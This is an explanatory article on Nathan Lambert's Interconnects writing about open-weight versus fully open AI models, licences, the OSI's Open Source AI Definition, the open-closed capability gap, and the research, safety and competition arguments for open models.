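# Nathan Lambert's Interconnects on open and closed AI models, and on what counts as open source

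## What Lambert means by an open model

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who trains language models and writes *Interconnects*, a newsletter and podcast about how developers build these models and who gets to use them. A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed: they withhold the weights and sell access through their own products or through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and NVIDIA in the United States, put weights online for anyone to download. Lambert thinks research, safety and competition need more of these open models, while critics think the most capable ones are too dangerous to give away. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "open", which developers apply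 to quite different kinds of release.

According to Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert arrived at Berkeley in 2017 to write a doctorate on microelectromechanical systems, switched to AI, and in May 2022 joined Hugging Face, whose website hosts many of the world's open models. In October 2023 Lambert moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, and worked there on Olmo, a family of models that Ai2 publishes with their training data and code, and on Tülu 3, a 2024 post-training project. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Lambert left Ai2 in 2026. In November Lambert told subscribers about Trillium Labs, a new nonprofit for post-training, in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), and gave a talk at Cornell as Trillium's executive director,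 *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026).

Lambert has a stake in the argument, because someone who runs a nonprofit of this kind gains when funders and governments decide that open models matter. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture to Harvard's AI safety course on 22 October, Lambert (2026) listed "a differentiated career path" among the reasons for building them. PulseAugur's *AI Analyst Nathan Lambert Reframes Blog for Open Science Mission* reported that Lambert has disclosed advising agreements with Arcee AI, a start-up that trains open models, and Mercor, which supplies training data. Lambert also has a financial incentive in the other direction, and wrote on leaving Ai2 of having come very close to taking a job in industry. These interests are worth remembering where the numbers are Lambert's own, such as the estimates of how far open models trail closed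 ones, though they don't determine whether the arguments are right.

### What a developer can release

A developer who finishes a model has several things to publish or hold back, and each of them gives outsiders something different.

With the weights, an outsider can run the model on hardware they choose, without sending data to the maker or relying on the maker to keep a service running. They can also train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), compress it, or study its internal computations. In practice, the model's size limits who can do this. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer Willison (2026). Amazon's coding model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is smaller but still far too large for a home computer. Its most compact official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least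 four or eight current data-centre chips, depending on the type, according to *Amazon Ergo* (2026) by the German news site KIberblick.

Someone who has only a model's weights cannot know for certain what text it learned from, and cannot repeat the training. A researcher who also has the training data can check whether the model had already seen the questions in a test, look for the source of a false statement, or leave out some of the text and train again. The training code shows how the model was trained, so an outsider with the data, the code and enough computing power can rebuild the model and change one step at a time to see what difference it makes. Some developers also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights from partway through training, which researchers can use to see when an ability appears.

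Documentation is usually a technical report. Other developers can borrow methods from it, though they have to take the results on trust if the data stay private. The licence determines only what people who have the files may legally do with them.

### Open weights, open source and the ground between

In the Harvard lecture Lambert drew one main distinction within this list, between "open weights" and "open source". "Open weights" means anyone can download the trained weights and run them. "Open source" means "weights plus training data and code, for replication, modification or study". Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM are open-weight models. The open-source examples are fewer and come from smaller organisations: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, Olmo and Tülu from Ai2, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and Marin, a project of the nonprofit-funded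 lab Open Athena. Lambert also calls these models "fully open", which is the clearer term, because "open source" has an older meaning in software and a disputed one in AI.

Amazon (2026) announced Ergo as a "fully open-weights model", which means people can download all of the weights. That does not make Ergo a fully open model in Lambert's sense, which also requires the data and the training code.

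In the lecture, Lambert places releases on a spectrum from closed to open, and credits the idea to the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman. Solaiman's 2023 paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* sorts releases into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) summarises Solaiman's point as being that readers should judge openness by several factors, such as the licence, the cost of running the model and access to the data, instead of classing models as either open or closed. Lambert's main example of an intermediate case is Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of models, for which the company publishes much of the training data but not all of it.

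The gradient describes releases better than a yes-or-no test does, but it can put two models at the same point for quite different reasons. One maker may have kept the data, while the other wrote a restrictive licence. A university laboratory will mind the missing data, and a cloud company will mind the licence, so for most practical purposes it helps to ask about each component separately, as Lambert does with licences.

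### Licences are a separate question

Permissive licences let anyone use, change, sell and pass on a model as long as they keep the licence notice with it. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, while Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences. In 2025 the Linux Foundation added OpenMDW, a permissive licence that covers weights, data and code together.

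Many developers instead write their own licence and add conditions, which Lambert groups into three types. A revenue gate requires companies with revenue above a set level to sign a separate agreement. Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open have one at $20 million for companies that sell inference, the service of running a model for others. A branding rule requires users to display the model's name. Under the licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to show "Kimi K2" prominently on its interface. Willison noted that this paragraph was Moonshot's only change to the MIT text. Lambert says such rules have largely never stuck. Use restrictions rule out certain purposes through an acceptable-use policy. In its terms for Gemma 1 to 3, Google also reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but it later moved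 to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Courts have not yet tested many of these conditions.

Ergo's licence requires some companies to have a contract with Amazon. KIberblick explains that this affects only companies that host the model for other people's requests. The $20 million threshold counts the total revenue of the company and its affiliates over twelve months, not just what they earn from Ergo. A supermarket chain above the threshold would therefore need a contract to sell access to an Ergo endpoint, even as a sideline, but not to use Ergo for the support chat in its own app. Everyone, whatever their income, must follow the acceptable-use policy, which prohibits deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. One day after the release, people were already sharing versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards bypassed, which breaches the licence but leaves them with the weights.

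Lambert's slide on custom licences carries the warning that "These are NOT open-source licenses". The reason lies in a rule much older than language models. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998, keeps a definition of open source for software, under which a licence may not discriminate against people or against fields of use. A developer who bars a program from weapons research or from hiring decisions may have excellent motives, and the licence still fails. Acceptable-use policies run straight into this rule. So do revenue gates, since they treat a large hosting company differently from everyone else. The rule fits branding requirements less neatly, because even permissive licences ask users to keep a notice, although a requirement that starts at 100 million users does single out large firms. (The OSI published a separate definition for AI in October 2024, and Lambert's quarrel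 with it is mainly about data.)

"Open source" therefore has two meanings in the same lecture. A licence is open source if its terms meet the OSI's rules for software, but a model is open source only if its data and code are public too. DeepSeek's models are not open source in this second sense, although their licence is open source.

Whether revenue gates will last is unsettled. In August, China Economic Review (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *China's Moonshot AI in talks* that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3. The talks were at an early stage. The argument for such terms is that someone has to pay for the next model, and Lambert concedes that nobody yet knows how open developers will keep funding new ones. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect and co-hosts the podcast, sees the trend as a step backwards.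 In the December episode of *Interconnects* (Lambert, 2026), he recalled that developers had moved to open licences after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and he doubted that Ergo could bring Amazon enough money to justify the legal trouble for its customers. Lambert wanted to hear from the companies whether revenue sharing works for them before calling it a lasting change. The gate changes almost nothing for a researcher who runs K3 or Ergo in a laboratory.

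### Six models compared

A model's licence reveals little about its other components, as a side-by-side comparison shows. Olmo 3, from November 2025, is the fully open example. Willison, in *4 posts tagged "nathan-lambert"*, observed that Ai2 includes the full training data, process and checkpoints. The directory labindex's *Ai2* lists the Olmo family's licence as Apache 2.0. The rows for Nemotron, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 follow Lambert's descriptions.

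Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot's statement, in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), lists three tools: a communication library for training very large models, a fast implementation of one of K3's components, and a sandbox system for training agents. These are useful to other developers, but they are not a recipe for training K3, and the list does not include the training data. Ergo's licence prohibits using the model to reconstruct its training data, a clause that would have little point if Amazon had published the data.

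| Model | Weights | Data | Code | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Yes | Much, not all | Not specified by Lambert | "Really open", in Lambert's words |
| DeepSeek's models | Yes | No | Not the full training code | MIT |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Yes | No | Not the full training code | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Yes | No | Some infrastructure | Custom: revenue gate and branding rule |
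| Ergo (Amazon) | Yes | No | None announced | Custom: revenue gate for hosts, use restrictions |

Although Olmo 3 and Gemma 4 have the same licence, they give researchers very different material. Gemma 4 gives researchers much the same material as Ergo, but it would be far simpler for a hosting company to deal with.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Lambert tracks how open and closed models compare using the open-closed gap, which is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method. The scores come from an index that combines many tests into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or the one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Lambert traces the best closed score on that index over time. When a new open model is scored, Lambert looks for the most recent leading closed model that it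 beats. The gap is the time since that closed model came out.

Ergo scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index. Lambert said this put it six months behind closed models, which goes back to about the start of June 2026, and he named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the closed model for comparison. Chinese open-weight models had been four to six months behind, depending on the measure, and earlier American ones eight to nine, so Ergo was the first American open-weight model to come within the Chinese range. It was still not the best open model, since Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the same index, in the low 40s according to Lambert and 47 according to KIberblick, which cited The Register.

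The method tends to make the gap look slightly long, because closed scores rise in jumps. Suppose one closed model scores 36 in June, the next scores 42 in August, and an open model reaches 38 in December. The gap is six months if counted from June, the date of the closed model it beat, but four if counted from August, when closed models first passed 38. The range is only two months wide, so a two-month difference matters, and the qualifier "depending on the measure" is important.

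A single index also hides large differences between tasks. In Amazon's own comparison, Ergo beats GPT-5.5 on all twelve measures, which agrees with Lambert's placing. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Ergo scored 74.2, above two current closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (71.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2). But on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, it scored 21.3, far below Opus 5.5 (61.2) and GPT-6 Astra (67.9). Six months is a fair summary of the average gap, but it poorly describes both coding, where one could reasonably say the gap has closed, and scientific work, where it is still large.

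All of these figures concern open-weight models, and fully open models are further behind. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) placed Snowball, the Marin project's latest model, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That gap cannot simply be added to Lambert's, because he uses the best closed model of any size for comparison. Feuer attributes the gap partly to the scarcity of good public data for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Other young laboratories buy private datasets from brokers, which a developer who has promised to publish everything cannot easily do. In his farewell to Ai2, Lambert judged that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and still losing ground.

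## The Open Source Initiative's definition and Lambert's verdict on it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires open source software to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can read its weights like code and much of its training text belongs to other people. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), released as version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, sets out what a developer must publish instead.

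The definition starts from four freedoms from the free software movement. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights under OSI-approved terms and the complete code for training and running the system under an OSI-approved licence. The developer must also publish "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

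These conditions also apply to a developer who releases only weights and wants to call them open source. DeepSeek's models have a permissive licence but come without the full training code, so they do not meet the conditions.

### From draft 0.0.9 to version 1.0

In August 2024, Lambert reviewed an earlier draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition, version 0.0.9. Over the next two months, the OSI rewrote the clause on data and tightened the one on code.

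| | Draft 0.0.9 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of data information | To let a skilled person recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data" | To let a skilled person build an equivalent system, with no mention of which data |
| Description of the data | Examples of what it would cover, such as provenance and selection | A complete description of all data, including data the developer cannot share |
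| Where to get the data | No separate list | Lists of all public data and all data obtainable from third parties, even for a fee |
| Code | The code used to train and run the system | The complete code, as a full specification of data processing and training |
| Terms for data information | Licences that comply with the OSI's software definition | "OSI-approved terms" |

The draft listed the contents of the description only as examples, but version 1.0 required them. The OSI made most of these changes in its first release candidate and added the word "complete" in the second, as recorded in *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC2 is available for comments*.

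The OSI also changed its position on the data themselves. When it announced draft 0.0.9, it called training data "a benefit, not a requirement". *The Open Source AI Definition RC1 is available for comments* later gave the basic requirement as "if you can share the data you must". The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* likewise includes all legally shareable data among the things people need to modify a system. But the text of version 1.0 requires only the descriptions and lists. A developer who owns a dataset and could lawfully publish it, but only describes it, therefore seems to comply with the definition but not with the OSI's own explanation of it.

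### A compromise, mainly for regulators

Lambert wrote Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* after *MIT Technology Review* announced that a definition finally existed. He thought the announcement was misleading because the text was still a draft. He called it "clearly a compromise around data" between people who want enough detail to reproduce a model, as Ai2, EleutherAI and the LLM360 project provide, and people who consider a model open source if they can pick it up and use it, like Llama. He found the compromise reasonable because broken links, removed files and lawsuits make datasets harder to preserve than code.

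Lambert didn't expect the definition to change what companies do. He thought developers would go on using Llama whether or not it technically counted as open source. He saw the benefit in regulation, where lawmakers could treat open source systems differently from others, for example in later versions of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. Members of the OSI's board described a similar motive the day after the release. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) reports that board member Sayeed Choudhury said pending regulation had spurred the OSI on, and that regulators were already using the term "open-source AI" without defining it.

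An exemption of this kind needs someone to decide which systems qualify, and Lambert noted that the OSI had largely avoided that job. The OSI still reviews legal documents, not individual systems. Reviewing systems would be hard. According to the OSI's report on the drafting process, volunteers tried to check 13 systems against the drafts, but most could not reach a conclusion because they could not find the necessary documentation.

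A strict definition could also hurt some of the people an exemption is meant to help. One commenter on the second release candidate pointed out that the EU's AI Act makes exceptions for open source without defining it. If judges took the OSAID as their guide, a hobbyist who publishes a model without extensive documentation might lose the exception.

### Why the definition stops short of the data

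Lambert gave two legal reasons for not requiring developers to release all their data. The European Union and other institutions do not count text under ordinary copyright as open data, even if anyone can read it online. Personal data need more careful handling than source code, and developers should not readily pass them on. In both cases, a developer may have the right to train on the material but not to redistribute it. A commenter on draft 0.0.9 described Japanese copyright law this way.

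His example was Dolma, the dataset Ai2 had published for training language models. He wrote that only some of it was "totally clear of these questions", and he asked what would happen to a dataset's open source status if its publisher later had to remove personal data under European privacy law. Dolma is "open data" in the sense Lambert used, because people can easily download it and train on it. But if the phrase means data that everyone has a clear legal right to copy and share, only part of Dolma qualifies, and a definition built on that meaning could exclude the Olmo models, which are among the most open in existence.

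The supply of unrestricted data was also shrinking. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that feed training datasets, including Dolma and C4, an older web collection. From 2023 to 2024, new restrictions put at least 5% of C4's text entirely off limits, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. These restrictions reduce the supply only if developers respect them or somebody enforces them. Lambert worried that they would hurt open developers most, because open developers publish their sources and so expose themselves to complaints, while large closed companies can build their own crawlers and not disclose what they collect.

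A definition doesn't force anyone to publish anything, which weakens Lambert's legal argument that a workable one "cannot require parties to commit potentially illegal acts with data". A developer who cannot share the data can use a different label, and a commenter on the draft proposed "open weights" for this case. Justifying a looser definition also requires the premise that a label is of little use if hardly any good model can qualify for it. Willison (2024), in *Debate over “open source AI” term brings new push to formalize definition*, made that argument explicitly. He knew of no model trained entirely on openly licensed data that came near the best open-weight models of the time, and he valued "open source" mostly as a quick guide to his rights.

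### Lambert's three test cases

Lambert thought people would learn what the definition meant by trying it on awkward examples, and he suggested three.

In the first, a developer takes a model that is not open source and fine-tunes it on fully public data. The result cannot be open source under the draft, and Lambert agreed. The public data covers only the last stage of training, and an outsider still cannot find out what the base model was trained on. The same goes for a vision model built from a language model and a separately trained image encoder, if the encoder is not open source. Version 1.0 keeps this rule, which affects a lot of people. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face for a talk published in the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, and found that most build on existing ones.

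The second case is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Suppose Google published Gemma's pretraining data but kept the larger teacher model that Gemma learned from. Lambert thought Gemma should still fail, because outsiders would lack the teacher's outputs, which also shaped the weights. The final definition has no rule about teacher models. One could treat the teacher's outputs as training data, which the developer might only have to describe, or argue that nobody can build an equivalent model without the teacher. Publishing the stored outputs would largely solve the problem, since others could then repeat the training without the teacher.

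The third case is the order of the training data, which can affect a model's final weights. Lambert asked how specific the released code has to be to recreate a model trained on a particular sequence, and expected that the community might demand more as models became more complex. Version 1.0 is stricter here than the draft he was reading, because the code must now fully specify how the developer did the training, including the settings. That seems to cover the order. But the definition only requires that people can build a "substantially equivalent" system, and a model trained on the same text in a different order might well count as one.

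### Lambert's position since version 1.0

Lambert does not appear to have published an assessment of version 1.0. He came closest in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models*, dated 30 October 2024, two days after the release, where he wrote that current efforts to define open source AI "have too much agreement". The complaint is odd, because people were already attacking the definition. He compared the situation to the often contentious early years of open source software, and wrote that there was a lot to learn before anyone knew what an open AI ecosystem would look like. He probably meant that people were settling the question too early. In an earlier post, Interconnects' *The koan of an open-source LLM*, he had offered his own definition while arguing that none "will ever just work".

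He also wanted a definition that works without Meta, which at the time dominated people's understanding of open source AI, used restrictive licences and could stop releasing models at any time. On paper, the OSAID meets this condition. Llama 2 failed even though two Meta employees were in the volunteer group that examined it. Olmo passed, although neither Ai2 nor Lambert was among the endorsers the OSI announced at the launch.

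Lambert's usage in 2026 is stricter than the OSAID, because he requires an open source model to come with its data. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, from August, he calls NVIDIA's Nemotron models "nearly open-source", because NVIDIA releases the training code and all the data it legally can. Under the OSAID, developers may withhold data they can't legally share. Nemotron falls short of Lambert's standard, but it could still meet the OSI's if NVIDIA describes the missing data fully and the licence terms are acceptable.

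This may not be a change of mind, since he was already writing about "truly open source models" in August 2024, when he defended the compromise as a public standard. He also isn't always so strict. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026), written for a non-technical audience, uses the popular term in its title.

### The case against the definition

The most common objection to the OSAID is that it is too weak because it does not require developers to release the training data. Barker (2024), who blogs about Linux and open source, argued that people cannot really study or modify a system without its complete training data. A researcher who retrains a model without some of its text needs the rest to stay exactly the same. If she has to substitute similar data, she cannot tell which change caused the difference.

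The OSI's answer depends on what counts as modifying a model. People who want to change an existing model generally work from its weights and don't need the original data, because the model has already learned the patterns in them. The OSI adds that open source software never had to be reproducible either, and that groups who want reproducibility can ask for it in addition. The OSI's account of modification fairly describes fine-tuning, but it doesn't help Barker's researcher. The OSAID promises a freedom to study as well as to modify, and the OSI accepts that training data are valuable for study, so the critics have the stronger argument on this point.

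The process behind the decision gives the OSI only modest support. Early in 2024, volunteers examined four systems and voted on which components people need. Their votes put training datasets in the category "maybe required". The OSI says it drew the line just above that category "arbitrarily", to test whether a definition that didn't require data would exclude models such as Llama. It also wanted to include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States. The resulting definition separates these models, but that isn't evidence that people can study a model properly without its data.

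The OSI has a stronger argument from fields such as medicine, where a hospital cannot publish patient records. With the training code and a detailed description of the data, another hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. This argument doesn't justify accepting data that is for sale, which the OSI compares to a part that people can buy for an open hardware design. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Zaitsev objected that a system is not open source unless its training data is freely available to everyone.

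The lawyer Mitchell, in *Open Source When We Say So*, complained instead that the OSAID requires "OSI-approved" terms rather than open source ones. In software, a licence can be open source without being OSI-approved, since the OSI has refused to approve licences that met its definition when it thought them redundant. Under the OSAID, a developer could release everything under a new licence that lets anyone do anything, and the system would still not be open source AI until the OSI approved the licence. Mitchell suspected that the drafters might not have noticed what they were claiming. Draft 0.0.9 already used the phrase for code and weights, and the OSI extended it to data information in the final text.

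The OSI has explained that it wrote "terms" instead of "licences" for weights because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers them. This does not answer Mitchell's point about approval. In a broader defence, Choudhury asked which other group was better placed to define open source AI.

### How far people use it

A year after the release, FOSS Force (2025) reported that Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, two prominent critics, were still unconvinced. In 2026, *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, called adoption "minimal" and found no open source AI among the 40 downloadable models in its sample. RedMonk had picked models that compete commercially, which left out Olmo and Pythia, so the result is better evidence about the market than about whether anyone can meet the standard.

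The definition has had more influence on governments. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding vocabulary with four levels. "Weights available" covers models with restrictive licences, and "open weights" covers models with open source licences. "Open source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. "Open source AI with open data" allows no exceptions. The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft the text and acknowledged that the third level is stricter than the OSAID about exceptions for data. NVIDIA's policy for Nemotron resembles the third level, while Lambert's usage is closest to the fourth.

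Others have passed over the OSAID. In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* said AI has no consensus like the one in software, and adopted the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework as the institute's standard. That standard accepts a thorough, auditable account of the data in place of the data itself, which is close to the OSI's position.

The Open Source Initiative plans to revise its definition. Its job advertisement for a new executive director listed building consensus around "the next version" among the duties. Duane O'Brien got the job in April 2026, and according to FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026), the community was still concerned about the current version when he took over.

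## The case for open models: research, safety and competition

Lambert has three main reasons for wanting more open models: outsiders can do research on them, the public can check them for faults, and they keep a few companies from controlling AI. Some of these benefits require only the weights, but others depend on the training data, which most open developers don't release.

### Research

Lambert made the research argument for open models in *Why I build open language models*, an October 2024 Interconnects essay about his first year at Ai2. He argued that people learn more about a system when they can take it apart than when they can only send it questions, and that outsiders will try things the developers never thought of or had no time for. Lambert called his job "white rice research". Ai2 trained solid models that didn't quite beat Meta's, documented every step and maintained the datasets,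 so that new groups could pick up its unfinished ideas.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) shows what access to training data can add to research on how models store facts. For some relations, a simple linear formula converts a model's internal representation of one item, such as a country, into that of a related item, such as its capital. For others, no such formula works. The researchers counted how often the paired names appeared together in Olmo's training text, and used checkpoints to follow the model through training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, the formula consistently worked once the pairs had appeared together at least a thousand times, no matter when in training they reached that count. Nobody outside Meta or Alibaba could make these counts for Llama or Qwen.

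Most people who build on open models still choose ones without public data. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. The report grew out of the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American investment in open models, which began in August 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million, and 69% of the fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models uploaded in February 2026 were based on it. Ai2's models gained 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen gained more than 600 million in a slightly shorter period.

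Download counts are only a rough guide to use, because they include every automated request, and a company that downloads a model once may use it for years. Two fully open models, Pythia-160m and SmolLM2-135M, are among the ten most downloaded with under a billion parameters, but software tests fetch small models like these repeatedly. Derivatives are better evidence for the research argument, because making them takes work. They show that people can build a great deal with weights alone, though work like Merullo's also needs the data. A reader who had used Olmo's checkpoints commented under Lambert's essay that, with Llama already available, releasing Olmo makes little difference to bad actors but an enormous difference to researchers.

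The main objection is that outsiders are studying the wrong models, because an ability or fault that appears only in the strongest closed systems can't be found in Olmo. Lambert partly concedes this. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a March 2026 Interconnects conversation with the policy writer Dean Ball, he called his work at Ai2 "the foundation of research" but said it was "totally falling behind the frontier". He answers the objection by arguing that research on open models influences later models. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), he wrote that this happened when researchers in both the United States and China did their science on Llama, and that Qwen has since taken Llama's place. This is plausible but hard to check, since closed developers rarely disclose which published ideas they have used.

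### Safety and the "many eyes" argument

Lambert borrows his safety argument from open-source software. In their June 2026 op-ed, Lambert and Xu quote the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Lambert's 2024 essay cites XZ, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, in which someone had hidden a backdoor. The engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins had slowed slightly, and he could trace the cause because the code was public.

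Even when a model's weights are public, nobody can read them the way Freund read that code. A programmer can work out what a suspicious line of code does and change only that line. Researchers can test a model with prompts, study its internal activity or fine-tune it, but they may still miss a harmful behaviour if nobody tries the input that triggers it. Fixes to open models are also harder to spread. The maker of a closed model can replace it for all users at once, while a corrected open model does not help people who keep using the old weights or have already built on them.

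Lambert and Xu's examples are more modest than the saying. They write that engineers can tune out unwanted behaviour such as censorship and fix bugs in the software that runs the models, and they mention the privacy of running a model in-house. Tuning a model and running it in-house require only its weights. Fixing bugs in the software involves ordinary source code, where the many-eyes argument works as well as it always has.

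In 2025 Lambert wrote that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek because the models come from China, even though their weights are open. Some of these companies would run the models on their own hardware, and they know that weights cannot send data back to their makers. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, replied that the root problem is the undisclosed training data. Without it, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model will put backdoors into the code it writes. Inspecting Qwen's weights does not settle the matter as inspecting source code could. The same doubt applies to Western models with undisclosed data, so companies that prefer those are trusting the maker.

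Publishing the training data would help, though a model would still be harder to check than a program. Investigators could search the text for planted examples, but it may run to trillions of words, and they would have to repeat the training to confirm that the published text produced the weights. On this point the safety argument favours fully open models, but even for them it is weaker than the software analogy suggests.

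Lambert's other safety argument is that regulators could study open models directly instead of relying on access that companies arrange. An agency with the weights can test a model without asking anyone, and test exactly the same model again a year later. With the training data, it could also look for personal information or copyrighted text. But the agency learns much less this way about Claude or GPT, which are more capable. To study those, it still needs the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. Lambert acknowledges in his essay that a flourishing open ecosystem would still include many closed models, and that much of AI oversight doesn't depend on how a developer releases a model.

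### Competition and the record of open source software

Lambert wrote the op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* with Kevin Xu of the newsletter Interconnected, and they published it themselves after many media outlets turned it down. They feared that Washington would restrict open models, deliberately or by accident. Lambert and Xu begin with the history of software. By their figures, more than 90% of the world's software builds on open source, which has produced over $8 trillion in economic benefits. Students learned to program without paying large companies, Facebook's founders built its first version with free tools, and Linux gave people an alternative to Windows. Lambert and Xu say that AI changes none of this. They argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are a "duopoly" and that open-weight models are the only counterweight available to start-ups, universities and businesses.

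The "No" needs more defence than they give it. A programmer who improves Linux can send the change to the maintainers, who can merge it into the version everyone uses. But people who fine-tune Qwen mostly end up with separate models, and Alibaba decides what goes into the next Qwen. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert lists the ability to merge and share parts of models among the breakthroughs that might let open models win, so he evidently doesn't think they work like Linux yet.

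Open models also cost far more to make than open source software. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open source software depends on labour, which engineers are free to contribute, while training a model takes a lot of money for hardware and energy. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, relies on open models for his own research and sees good arguments for them, but he complains that self-interest on all sides keeps the debate shallow.

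A narrower argument does not depend on the analogy. When several companies can host the same weights, a customer can switch between them or run the model in-house. A closed developer then cannot charge much more for a task that an open model does equally well. This price competition requires only open weights and a licence that lets companies host the model, though published data and training code would also help a newcomer build a competing model.

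It is hard to say how much pressure this puts on closed companies. Lambert and Brand compare open models with each other, so their figures don't show how many customers would otherwise have paid for Claude or GPT. The open side is also concentrated. In February 2026, by their figures, people downloaded Qwen more than twice as often as the models of the next eight major organisations combined. "Duopoly" is an exaggeration by Lambert's own count, since he had counted four substantial providers of closed models four months before the op-ed.

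Lambert raised a more serious difficulty in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (November 2026). Chips are scarce, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so many, so companies hosting open models hardly compete on price. If these hosts charge large margins too, open models are not the cheap commodity that the argument depends on. As long as this continues, he expects closed companies to win through their scale and tighter integration of models, chips and data centres.

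### Behind closed models, but complementary to them

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert judged that by far the most likely outcome was for open models to stay some months behind closed ones. He thought the leading closed laboratories had a better sense of which abilities matter and kept making new, more valuable tasks possible. Once an open model can do one of these tasks, the cost of doing it drops sharply. A business might therefore use a closed model for the hardest work and a small, cheap, fast open model for the repetitive parts. Several companies building AI agents had asked Lambert for specialised models of this kind, and he thought too few existed. In the longer term, he expected open models to matter most for research and for the spread of AI outside the wealthiest countries.

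An open model that complements closed models restrains closed companies less than a full substitute would, because customers who need the best model for the hardest work still have to pay what its maker asks. Lambert seems content with that, since he told Ball that AI would not be sustainable as a business "if everything is open".

His forecast has also shifted. In February 2026 he wrote that the gap was holding steady, but in March, when Ball asked whether it would widen in the near future, he answered "a hundred percent" and cited the closed companies' advantages in data and talent. Amazon's Ergo, which was six months behind in December, does not yet show the gap widening. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* takes the opposite view to Lambert's. The firm divides AI development into eras that each begin with a breakthrough at a closed laboratory, and finds that in each era open models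 have matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. The gap could still be steady if the breakthroughs are also coming faster.

Ball gave a political reason to want open models even if they are worse than closed ones. He was speaking just after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Foreign governments, he said, already worried that an American president might switch off the closed models their public services use, and American companies might now have similar fears. He called open weights an "insurance policy" because nobody can withdraw a model that is already on a user's own computers. He was optimistic about open models in the long run but fairly pessimistic about the next five years.

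### Who would pay

Demand for open models does not cover the cost of training them, and Lambert has said that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build them. The best-known reason is to "commoditise the complement", which means giving away something that makes a company's own product more valuable or weakens its rivals. Lambert explained Meta's Llama releases this way in 2024. A commenter who had worked at Meta replied that the company had to train a good model for its own products anyway, so releasing it cost nothing extra. By March 2026 Lambert doubted that the strategy could last, because nobody had ever used it with something that "costs a trillion dollars to make".

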